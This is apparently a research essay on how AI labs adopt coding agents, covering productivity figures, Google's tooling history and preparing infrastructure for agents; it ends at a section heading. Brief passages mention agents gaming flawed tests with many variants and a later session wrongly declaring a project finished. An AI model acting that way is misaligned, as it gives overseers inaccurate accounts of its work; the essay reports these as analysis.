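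The 80% figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is conservative in some ways, because the system for tracing authorship has gaps and the remaining 20% includes code that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more by also counting scripts and experimental code. But the share of lines Claude writes is not its share of the work. Claude gets credit for every line of a change it writes, even if an engineer spent a day deciding what the change should do and only ten minutes having Claude write it.

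Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Lines of code measure quantity, and agents may write more code than a task needs. In a March 2026 poll, research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks even that was somewhat too high. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that code per active contributor at OpenAI has also risen several-fold since before 2025.

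Together, Anthropic's two figures suggest that Claude has mostly added code rather than taken over a fixed amount. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 80%, then 640 come from Claude and 160 from elsewhere. Those 160 lines are more than the old total, although some are automatically generated or really Claude's. The calculation is rough because the two figures may not cover exactly the same staff.

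At least some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes should not be counted as four years of labour saved. The gain is closer to what factory owners got by rearranging their machines.

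### How Anthropic rates its own automation

A lab could produce most of its code with agents and still organize its research as before. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the rise from under 1% to 26% at AL4, is meant to measure the division of work more directly. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the series begins in August 2025 and that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any measured subset of the research.

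Mint describes the index as a prototype built from Slack messages and other internal work records. In outline, the method collects evidence of what people and agents did, sorts it by kind of research work, and assigns each kind a level on the scale. Anthropic's September post on the index says that Anthropic's models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

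Claude may rate work that resembles its own too generously, but incomplete records could mislead a human rater too. If a researcher writes in Slack that "Claude found the bug and fixed it" but leaves out the hour she spent ruling out two wrong explanations, a rater might see AL4 where the work was AL3. Missing records could also lower ratings, if an agent does a routine job so smoothly that nobody mentions it. Anthropic could check for these errors by having researchers rate a sample of their own projects without seeing Claude's ratings. It could also use the same version of Claude as the rater every month, so that a change in the rater isn't mistaken for a change in the research. According to Engadget, Anthropic thinks other labs could reproduce the index with their own data and have a third party validate it.

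The speed of the rise partly reflects where the boundaries between levels fall. More than 90% of Anthropic's research work was at AL3 or above in August, so roughly two-thirds of it was at AL3 itself. If much of that work is just below AL4, a modest improvement in the agents could move a large part of it to AL4 within months, with only a small change in daily work. An average level, or the share of time that people still spend on each task, would be less sensitive to where the boundaries fall.

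Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, all under automated monitoring. That number would fit the early stage of Ball's forecast if one agent were equivalent to one worker, but an agent may be spending thirty seconds checking a log file or a day on a hard problem.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data and staff, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up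 would show other developers how to go faster.

### Google DeepMind

Google has published less. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's new frontier model on 30 September, before its public release. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, thousands of Google employees were already using the model for coding, research and writing, and its agents were helping to translate projects of more than 800,000 lines into another programming language. Staff therefore had the model before customers did. But these employees are a small part of Google's workforce, and the figure does not separate DeepMind's researchers from everyone else.

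Google has released data on how often agents succeed at real tasks inside the company. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from these data that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is about sixteen minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He contrasts these figures with benchmark-based forecasts, which imply tasks dozens of times longer. Google's data cover only one period, so they cannot show how quickly its researchers took up agents.

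Naam's numbers help correct the impression that the spending figures give, but researchers can use agents heavily even if the agents often fail. If an attempt takes a researcher two minutes to set up and could save her three hours, she should try it even when it will probably fail, provided that she can recognize a failure quickly. An 80% threshold therefore understates how useful agents are for this kind of work. If researchers do use agents this way, many of the agent-workdays in OpenAI's totals produced nothing usable.

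### How much of the speed is peculiar to labs

OpenAI's wider workforce provides a partial test of the claims about access and expertise. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that, through August 2025, the average employee spent less than 10% of their tokens on Codex. ChatGPT remained the default for months after Codex became available. The average engineer did not do most of their AI work with Codex until December 2025, and staff in legal, finance and recruiting followed around April 2026. So employees did not become heavy users within weeks, even though OpenAI had no procurement to go through. In summer 2025, OpenAI already had its own agent and developers and plenty of compute. Those advantages changed much less over the following year than the models did, which suggests that weak agents caused much of the early delay.

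Once the agents were good enough, however, OpenAI's staff adopted them quickly across all kinds of jobs. Legal, finance and recruiting staff started later than the engineers but switched much faster. Codex now generates more than 85% of the average lawyer's or recruiter's output tokens. Agents produce far more text per task than chatbots, so these employees may still take many of their questions to ChatGPT. Even so, non-technical staff took up agents within months, so basic use does not seem to depend on technical expertise.

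Expertise may matter more for how intensively people use the agents. Median use in OpenAI's research department grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. But use grew more in customer support (32-fold) than in engineering. The departments also started from different levels and have different amounts of work to delegate, so growth rates alone don't show how much of the difference is due to expertise.

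There is better evidence that early access to models matters. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it used internally and had not released. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable one reported about twice the productivity gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such estimates are unreliable measures of output, but if the newer model helps at all, Anthropic's researchers have an advantage that no customer, however well organized, could buy.

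No published figure isolates how competition or working alongside the agents' developers affects adoption. OpenAI publicly set a deadline of September 2026 for an automated "research intern" and says it met the goal. The deadline shows strong motivation, but the company might have pursued automated research just as hard without rivals.

Outside the labs, use is lower but also growing. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March, found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November. The median OpenAI researcher's spending roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October alone. Requests and spending are not directly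 comparable, because one request to an agent can use far more tokens than another, but the gap is wide enough that OpenAI's researchers probably increased their use faster.

Between August 2025 and June 2026, however, the number of Codex users who were not software developers rose 189-fold at customer organizations but only 12-fold inside OpenAI, which probably started from a much higher level. After reading OpenAI's September figures, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that coding agents took off there in 2026 as they did for "pretty much everyone else". If he is right, better models determined when agents took off everywhere, and the labs differed from other organizations mainly in how heavily they used agents.

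## What the spread of developer tools at large technology companies shows

Large technology companies are the closest precedent for a lab that adopts its own agents. Their engineers are skilled enough to judge a tool, their colleagues often build it, and the company controls the code that the tool works on. Google is the best-documented case because its engineers have published accounts of their internal tools for more than a decade, including tools that their colleagues ignored.

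### One repository and central teams

*Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that 95% of Google's developers used one shared repository, which held about two billion lines of code in January 2015. Nearly all of them worked on the latest version, so an improvement to a shared library or compiler reached them all at once. Specialist teams made these improvements. The compiler team typically issued more than 20 releases a year for C++ alone, and could search the whole codebase for anything a new release would break.

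This arrangement is expensive. Google found no commercial or open-source system that could manage a repository of that size, so it built its own, along with search, editing and testing tools that work at that scale.

Central control also made it easy to change code automatically. On a typical workday, Google's developers committed 16,000 changes and automated systems committed another 24,000. A tool called Rosie splits a large edit, such as replacing an outdated function everywhere, into small changes and sends each to the team that owns the code. As Rosie became popular, those teams had to review a steady stream of simple changes. In 2013, long before language models could write useful code, Google began to vet large edits in advance, weighing their benefit against reviewers' time, and the number of changes made through Rosie fell the following year.

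### Why engineers ignored a tool that found real bugs

Static analysis software checks code, without running it, for patterns that usually indicate a bug. Between 2006 and 2011, a small team at Google tried three times to get engineers to use FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes all three failures. At first, the team ran FindBugs every night and listed the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual routine.

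The team then sorted the findings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers worked through the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings but fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but too minor to be worth fixing. Finally, the team posted findings as comments in code review, where engineers would see them. But engineers lost confidence in the tool because of false alarms, and colleagues saw different results because each person could filter them. Google dropped the integration in 2011 when it replaced its review software.

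Google had more success when it built checks into the compiler, which every engineer has to run. Before turning on a new check, the responsible team fixed every existing instance of the problem it detects in the codebase. The team then set the check to stop code from building, because developers had ignored warnings. Of the developers who received one of these fixes, 57% were happy to get it and only 2% complained.

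Google created Tricorder, a platform that shows findings during code review, for checks that are too uncertain to stop a build. Its designers counted a finding as a false alarm whenever the developer took no action, even if the finding was correct. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and when complaints about a check pass a 10% threshold, the Tricorder team turns the check off until its author improves it. One check was always right but still drew roughly one complaint a week until the team reworded its message. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

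Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues published their account of Tricorder in 2015, nine years after the dashboard. Engineers had come to accept Google's checks even though the checks were still fairly simple, so more powerful analysis does not explain the change. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of getting engineers to adopt the tools, even at a company with skilled users, in-house developers and central control of the code.

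Critique, Google's most popular code-review tool, succeeded for similar reasons. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs write in *Critique* that the tool's developers kept it simple and turned down features that only a few people would use. One feature they did add shows who needs to act next on each change, which authors and reviewers used to work out over chat. Nobody had to learn a new process to use it, and authors and reviewers soon found it hard to imagine going back.

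### Code completion from 2022 to 2025

AI code completion suggests how to continue a line or block while a developer types. It fitted existing habits well, since code editors had offered simpler completions for years. Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022) reported in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* on more than 10,000 Google developers who used it over three months. The developers accepted 25 to 34% of suggestions, and the accepted suggestions made up about 3% of new code, measured in characters. The time between one build or test and the next was 6% shorter than in a control group.

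Developers rejected two-thirds of code completions, a rate at which a static check would not have lasted long in Tricorder. Completion survived because developers could reject a suggestion by simply continuing to type. Some errors still damaged trust, especially suggestions that looked correct and then failed to compile. In Go, about 8% of suggestions had this fault, and Google added an automatic check that removed 80% of them. Over the first six weeks, the acceptance rate for single-line completions rose 1.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold in languages without the check.

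Meta built its own tool, CodeCompose. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that Meta gave it to all its engineers, who accepted 22% of its suggestions, and that it wrote 8% of changed code. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) describes how Meta later switched to a model it had trained further on its own code. Few ordinary companies could have adapted a model to their work like this at the time.

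*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that by June 2024, Google's developers were accepting as many characters from its completion tool as they typed themselves. Features worked best when they appeared at the right moment and needed only one key press or click. Experiments failed to scale when users had to remember to start the feature.

Better engineering around the model also increased use. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu et al., 2026) describes a cache that reused earlier suggestions as a developer kept typing. Suggestions arrived sooner and stopped changing with every keystroke, and the share of code that came from completion rose 41% from its previous level. A lab whose researchers rarely use an agent may also be able to increase use somewhat without a better model.

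### What the shares of AI-written code count

In March 2025, AI completion supplied 28.7% of the code entering Google's editor counting text that developers copied and pasted, and 70.6% excluding it. Of every 100 characters, then, about 29 came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Because developers already typed so little, a tool could take over most of the typing and still leave much of the work of programming unchanged.

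Google has also reported that the share of new code written by AI across the company rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

| Date | Company | AI share | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Google | About 3% | New code, in characters |
| 2023 | Meta | 8% | Changed code |
| June 2024 | Google | 50% | Typed and AI-suggested characters, without pasted text |
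| October 2024 | Google | 25% | New code across the company |
| March 2025 | Google | 28.7% | Typed, AI-suggested and most pasted characters |
| March 2025 | Google | 70.6% | The same, without pasted text |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code across the company |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code across the company |

The apparent drop between June and October 2024 probably reflects a change in what Google counted. The company-wide series clearly rises, but the tools changed too. In 2024 most AI-written code probably came from completion, while by 2026 agents could write whole changes, so the series can't show how long engineers took to adopt any one tool.

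### Experiments on speed and output

An early experiment with GitHub Copilot, a commercial code completion tool, found that it made developers 56% faster. The participants were freelancers recruited through Upwork to do a short exercise, so the result was a poor guide to work inside a large company. In three later field experiments, at Microsoft and elsewhere, some developers had access to Copilot in their normal jobs and others did not. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) cites the pooled result for 4,867 developers, in which those with Copilot submitted 26% more pull requests (bundles of changes sent for review).

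Paradis and colleagues ran a randomized trial at Google in the summer of 2024. They asked 96 engineers to add a logging service to unfamiliar code, a task that involved ten files and 474 lines. Half could use three AI features and half had to turn them off. The AI group took 96 minutes on average, and the other group took 114.

After adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the adjusted result was not statistically significant. The trial found no clear sign that frequent users of AI tools gained more than occasional users. This may mean that people needed little practice to benefit from these features, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect of practice.

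Google also studied a feature called Transform Code, which edits code from a short written instruction. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 developers who started using it in 2024 with 18,000 who did not. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes per month than expected from their earlier output and the trend among non-adopters. The effect was largest in the first two months, then shrank.

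This estimate is less certain than its narrow confidence interval of 15.9 to 19.0% suggests. The time adopters actively spent coding each change, adjusted for its size, did not fall significantly, so more changes would mean more total hours of coding. Adopters may have gained those hours by spending less time looking things up, as their searches for information became 3.6% shorter. But developers may also have tried the feature just as they moved from planning a project to writing it. The increase remained when Tabachnyk and colleagues excluded people whose coding time had changed a lot, though they acknowledge that project phase could still have influenced the result.

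All these tools belong to an earlier generation, so their effects are little evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. They are more useful as evidence of how engineers adopt a tool and how much more work they finish when coding gets faster.

### First use, routine use and changed output

A new tool can be available for some time before people try it. It may be longer before they use it routinely, and the company's output may not change until after that.

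How soon developers first use a tool depends heavily on its design. Code completion has almost no delay because suggestions appear without anyone asking. Transform Code required a deliberate action, and a third of the developers in Google's comparison had not tried it by December 2024. Google then tested a small button that appeared next to any code a developer selected. In a month-long experiment with more than 10,000 people in each group, the button raised the number who sent at least one instruction by 64%.

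Routine use takes longer. Google's completion tool went from about 3% of new code to half of typed and suggested characters in roughly two years, but larger models and better engineering also contributed, so habit does not account for the whole delay. At OpenAI, employees had access to a capable agent for months before most relied on it. Even after its improvements, Transform Code users gave it an average of 11 instructions each per week, or about two per working day. But its number of weekly users was doubling within three months, so routine use of a newer tool can spread quickly once the tool works well.

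Changes in output are the hardest to observe. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, through three generations of AI tools. It compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Code completion raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

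The increase was much smaller for measures closer to finished software. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and issued only 1.3 times as many releases. The number of new apps rose across the major app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

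Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh human effort. For example, somebody has to review a pull request before it can become part of a project. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code was useless without more human effort.) At that value, if the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

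*G* = 1 / ∛(*θ*/*A*³ + 1 − *θ*).

Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. If *θ* is 0.5, a 1% increase in code initially raises output at the next stage by 0.5%. Doubling the code then raises that output by 21%, and multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, which is about the most that even unlimited code could add.

That ceiling assumes that people keep dividing their time as before, but Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would in practice move effort between stages. If engineers used the hours they saved on coding to review and test, more of the gain would reach users. The rise in releases could therefore be small partly because teams are still rearranging their work. Agents that work alone came into wide use only in 2025, so there has been little time to tell whether this is a lag or a permanent limit.

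The evidence is also incomplete for large companies, because the data exclude enterprise and internal software. Most of a lab's research code is internal and doesn't have to attract users, so weak demand for new apps hardly affects it. But somebody still has to decide whether an experiment's result is sound, and the lab still has to choose which results go into the next model. A lab could see the same drop-off at these steps.

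### Usage targets

Google's managers typically did not require engineers to use static analysis. The teams behind it had to persuade their colleagues to use it, so voluntary use was a sign that the tools helped. In 2025 and 2026, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft instead set targets for AI use or required it.

A usage target can get engineers to start using a tool sooner, particularly those who disliked an early version and never checked whether it had improved. It may also make use look routine before it is, because an engineer can meet a weekly target by giving an agent a few trivial jobs. The company's usage figures will then rise without any change in how she works. An output target would be harder to meet this way, but engineers could still submit more small changes and leave reviewers with more work.

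In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Meta trains its own models, employs many skilled engineers and was pressing them to use AI, so staff reluctance is unlikely to fully explain any shortfall there. If the agents were too weak, a usage target could do little to help. But disappointing results alone would not show whether the limit was capability or adoption.

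### How far the precedent applies to labs

The history of these tools supports part of the case for fast adoption. Engineers readily use a tool that fits into their existing work and wastes little of their time, and in-house developers can improve it through frequent experiments on thousands of colleagues. But in-house development doesn't guarantee a good fit. The people who built the three FindBugs integrations worked alongside their users and still misjudged what those users would tolerate.

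The precedent is weaker evidence about the kind of delegation labs now want. Tabachnyk and colleagues divide the use of AI in software engineering into three milestones: helping engineers with parts of their work, completing individual tasks under supervision, and handling the whole process from identifying a need to deploying a change. They place code completion and Transform Code at the first milestone. Neither tool changed who chose the work, who approved it, or how changes were reviewed, and engineers could ignore any suggestion without disrupting their work.

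An agent that runs overnight and returns a long report is in some ways closer to the FindBugs dashboard. The researcher has to make time to read the report, work out which findings matter and decide whether to believe them. A lab could reduce this burden by delivering results where researchers already discuss experiments and removing those that fail automatic checks. But an incorrect research result may be much harder to spot than code that does not compile.

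Google's 10% limit on false alarms doesn't transfer directly to agents either. A successful agent may save hours, while a static check usually prevents one small bug, so researchers can tolerate many more failures from agents if they spot those failures quickly.

Rosie is the closest case to what labs now face, because it produced more changes than the existing review process could comfortably handle. Google limited the changes even though it had central control and excellent tools. A lab that wants the full benefit of its agents would have to expand its capacity to review their work or decide which changes no longer need a human reviewer. Google adopted completion tools without having to make that choice, so their rapid uptake is weak evidence of how long a lab would take to make it.

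## Preparing research infrastructure for AI agents

Code completion worked in almost any codebase because the developer supplied whatever context the tool lacked. An agent working alone for several hours has to find that context itself. How well it can do so depends on how legible the lab's code, documents and systems are to agents, which the lab can improve by reorganizing them.

### Why benchmark success may not carry over

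A typical coding benchmark gives an agent a copy of a repository, a written description of a bug or feature, and an environment in which the code runs. The agent succeeds if its code passes hidden tests. Getting real work into this form takes a lot of effort. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) started with 5,694 pull requests from 12 repositories and ended up with 138 tasks. They used agents to write a setup script for each project, turn vague descriptions into precise specifications, and write the tests that most of the pull requests lacked.

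Nobody has prepared the infrastructure that agents would need for most of the work inside a lab. Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a training run slowed down overnight. The team's convention for naming runs may not be written down. The reason for an odd setting may be in a chat thread, or only in the memory of the engineer who chose it. The agent may not have permission to read the cluster's logs. If it attempts a fix, the tests may take an hour, or they may sometimes fail even when the code is correct. Records of earlier experiments could help, but perhaps only their author can tell which file belongs to which run. The tool for launching jobs may be a web page with buttons, which is harder for an agent to use than for a person.

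An agent could fail at any of these points even if it were a good researcher. A new employee would also struggle with many of them, but could ask a colleague and remember the answer next week.

### A product with no hand-written code

Harness engineering means building the tools, instructions and feedback that surround a model. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI built an internal software product this way. The team began with an empty repository in August 2025 and had Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users. Three engineers had directed most of the work, and the team had grown to seven.

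Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to an underspecified environment rather than a lack of ability in Codex. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked which tool, document or check it lacked, and then had Codex build it. Eventually Codex could, from a single request, reproduce a bug, fix it, operate the application to confirm the fix, respond to review comments and merge the change. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers were asleep.

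The preparation also needed upkeep. Codex copied existing patterns in the code, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. That took 20% of its working time, the same share the hypothetical research group diverted in the earlier J-curve example. The team later wrote its preferences down as rules and had background agents find violations and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

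Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built a version by hand for comparison. The team also had no old code to convert and was building a product, where it is usually easier than in research to tell whether something works. He warns that others should not expect the same autonomy without a similar investment, and that nobody yet knows how such a codebase will hold up over years.

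### Instructions and documents

An instruction file is a text file in the repository, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that lists commands, conventions and warnings. The agent's software loads it at the start of each session. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Google's Gemini CLI combines instruction files from three levels and adds more when the agent opens files in a subdirectory. This should help in a very large repository, where teams have different habits. LeadDev quotes an engineer, Fong-Jones, who says such repositories need AGENTS.md files throughout. Without them, she says, agents either miss local patterns or read so much code that they get worse at making changes.

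Lopopolo's team first put everything in one large file. The file took up space the agent needed for the task and the code, and it quickly went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents for a directory of longer documents.

An outdated instruction file can be worse than none if the agent trusts it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed a stale instruction file in about 90% of choices without a one-sentence fix the researchers had devised. Agents also ignore rules that are still valid. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into automatic checks, compared with 67.0% when the agent only had the rules in its prompt. Lopopolo's team also turned the rules it cared about most into automatic checks, and it put instructions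 for fixing each violation in the error messages Codex received.

Design documents record why the code is the way it is. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team kept plans, decision logs and lists of known defects in the repository because Codex had no access to Google Docs, chat messages or engineers' unwritten knowledge. A recurring agent compares the documents with the code, which shows what the program does, and proposes corrections where they no longer match. But if a research team abandons an idea and nobody writes down why, an agent has no such reference and may propose the idea again.

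### Tools and environments

Agents work better with commands that return numbers than with dashboard charts made for people. Lopopolo's team let Codex search logs and performance measurements and control a browser. Codex could then handle a request such as making the service start in under 800 milliseconds, because it could measure the start time after each attempt. The equivalent for research would be commands that return a run's loss, chip use or place in the queue. A command that reports a job as finished when half its machines have crashed would mislead an agent, whereas a person might notice something odd. Agents also need permission to run the commands, which a lab may withhold for security.

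The agent also needs an environment that it can set up the same way every time. In Lopopolo's project, each change gets its own running copy of the application with its own logs, so several agents can work at once without disturbing each other. The system deletes the copy and its logs when the task ends. Research jobs are harder to isolate because a lab can't give every agent its own copy of a training cluster, and the jobs may depend on particular chips, huge datasets or a file in somebody's personal directory.

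Lopopolo's team favoured "boring" tools because they tend to be stable and well represented in models' training data. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Anthropic chose the programming tools for Claude Code for similar reasons. A lab has less choice about the software it uses to train models, much of which is private and unusual.

Anthropic found that source control, the system that stores code and combines everyone's changes, had become its biggest development bottleneck. It used Git, the industry standard, which normally gives each user a full copy of the repository. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, and the automated test system fetched code about 25 million times a day. Anthropic had added several hundred internal copies of the repository to share the load, but these became harder to run as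 changes increased.

The company therefore built its own system, Scion, drawing on Google's Piper and Meta's Sapling, which both serve very large repositories. Scion is designed for agents that are always online, and it sends them only the data they need. Many jobs can query the server without fetching any code. Research and test jobs that need the code now get it in seconds instead of minutes, and the test system saves 25% of its processor capacity. Google may have less of this work to do because it had already built Piper for its human engineers.

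### Tests, records and small experiments

Agents run tests constantly, so a slow test suite delays them more than it delays a person who runs it twice a day. Flaky tests can also lead an agent to rewrite correct code or dismiss a real failure. Lopopolo's team often reran flaky tests rather than hold up a change, because it considered mistakes easy to correct. At Anthropic, thousands of changes were merging in parallel, and locking the whole repository for each one no longer worked. The company now focuses on testing changes after they merge and before they go into use, and Claude quickly fixes the conflicts that result.

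Records help an agent continue work that it does not remember doing. In Anthropic's guide to long-running agents, as Public Notes summarizes it, the first session creates a setup script, a progress log and an initial saved version of the code for later sessions. This can backfire if a later session sees how much is complete and wrongly declares the whole project finished, a failure listed in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, another summary of the guide. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, kept timestamped logs of every message, action and output from its agents, then used agents to search the logs for patterns.

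A useful record of an experiment would include the code version, data, settings, random seed and result, along with the reason for running it. Most of these are easy to capture automatically, but the researcher has to supply the reason. If the log omits failed runs, agents may waste compute repeating them.

A small proxy experiment uses few resources to predict the result of an experiment that would use many. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes an example from ordinary software. Claude was trying to speed up Anthropic's website, but measured times varied too much from run to run to show whether a change had helped. It switched to counting processor instructions, which gave a stable number. In one part of the program, removing 48% of the instructions cut the time by 78%. The instruction count correctly indicated that this part had become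 faster, but understated by how much.

Results in AI research can change with scale, so a proxy can mislead. An agent that tries 500 variants is also more likely than a person who tries five to find one that scores well only because of a flaw in the test. A lab would need to compare its proxies with larger runs periodically and replace those that no longer predict the larger runs' results well.

### Controlled tests of instruction files

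Instruction files are easy to add and remove, so researchers have tested them more than any other part of this preparation. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks of their own and 300 from the established benchmark SWE-bench Lite. They compared performance with no instruction file to performance with one written by an agent. On their own tasks, they also tested files written by the projects' developers.

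*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models on 17 tasks from three repositories, repeating each task three times under each condition. Claude Code attempted 15 of the tasks and Codex attempted all 17.

| Test | Tasks | Success with the file | Cost or effort with the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, agent-written file, SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 0.5% lower | Cost up 20% |
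| Gloaguen and colleagues, agent-written file, new tasks | 138 | 2% lower | Cost up 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developer-written file, new tasks | 138 | 2.4% higher | Cost up by at most 19% |
| Khatri, Claude Code | 15 | 55.6%, against 53.3% without | No significant change in tool use |
| Khatri, Codex | 17 | 56.9%, against 58.8% without | No change in tool use |

None of these differences in success is statistically significant, but developer-written files did significantly better than agent-written ones. Khatri also gave agents a set of topic pages to consult when needed, which made no clear difference either, but his sample was small. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

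The files did change how agents worked. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, agents used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Repository overviews did not help them find the relevant code. Khatri examined the failures that came closest to passing and found that the agents lacked skill, not information. In one case, the agent built a whole optimization step but introduced a bug.

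*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla et al., 2026) found that an AGENTS.md file cut the mean time to finish a task from 163 to 130 seconds and output tokens by 20%. Median token use fell less than the mean, which suggests that much of the saving came from a few runs that would otherwise have used very many tokens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) plausibly explains that a file might save money, even though agents have to read it every time, because one short repository-specific command may spare the agent a long series of failed attempts.

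One of Khatri's repositories contained such an instruction, a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the instruction file, Claude's runs of the full suite fell from 3.67 to 2.44 per attempt, and its average working time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, and the result rests on five tasks, so it needs repeating. If a similar warning stopped agents from launching needless jobs on a cluster, it could save a lab far more time than the roughly 10 minutes per attempt saved here.

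These experiments are weak evidence about labs' private code. Khatri excluded oversized repositories, repositories with competing sets of instructions, and tasks that required outside credentials. This was sensible for a controlled experiment, but it removed much of what makes a lab's systems difficult. Khatri's study and the one by Gloaguen and colleagues both used Python projects, and models may already know the usual Python tools from training. The results are a good reason not to write long general guides, but they do not show what happens when an agent needs a fact it cannot work out from the code.

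Researchers also do not yet know which kinds of instruction help, as *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out. A lab could test this on its own code by randomly withholding parts of its instruction files on routine tasks and comparing success, cost and time.

### When the preparation pays for itself

Suppose a project takes 12 person-months and saves each researcher 2% of their time, or a little over three hours a month. With 300 researchers, it saves 6 person-months every month and recovers the time spent on it in 2 months. With 30 researchers, it saves 0.6 person-months every month, and recovering the time takes 20 months.

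If the effort costs *C* person-months and saves each of *N* researchers a share *s* of their time, the payback time in months is

*T* = *C* / (*sN*).

A new model may make the preparation obsolete before then. If the preparation is useful for only *L* months, it is worthwhile only when *N* is greater than *C* / (*sL*). If *L* is 6, the group needs more than 100 researchers.

| Researchers | Cost in person-months | Payback time | Net gain if useful for 6 months |
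|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 | 2 months | 24 person-months |
| 100 | 12 | 6 months | 0 |
| 30 | 12 | 20 months | Loss of 8.4 person-months |
| 30 | 3 | 5 months | 0.6 person-months |

In the last row, agents do most of the preparation and the staff time falls to 3 person-months, so the small group saves slightly more time than it spends. Upkeep can easily erase that gain. If keeping the documents current takes half a person-month every month, the 300 researchers still recover the original 12 person-months in just over 2 months. The 30 researchers gain only 0.1 person-months a month after upkeep, so they would need ten years to recover the same 12.

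The same arithmetic applies to a team of 30 inside a large lab if nobody else uses its tools. Preparing systems that the whole lab shares is therefore easier to justify than preparing one team's scripts. However, as with electric motors, the time saved is only part of the benefit. Anthropic would probably have struggled to merge 30,000 changes a day with its old source control, however many hours its staff worked.

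### Whether better models make preparation unnecessary

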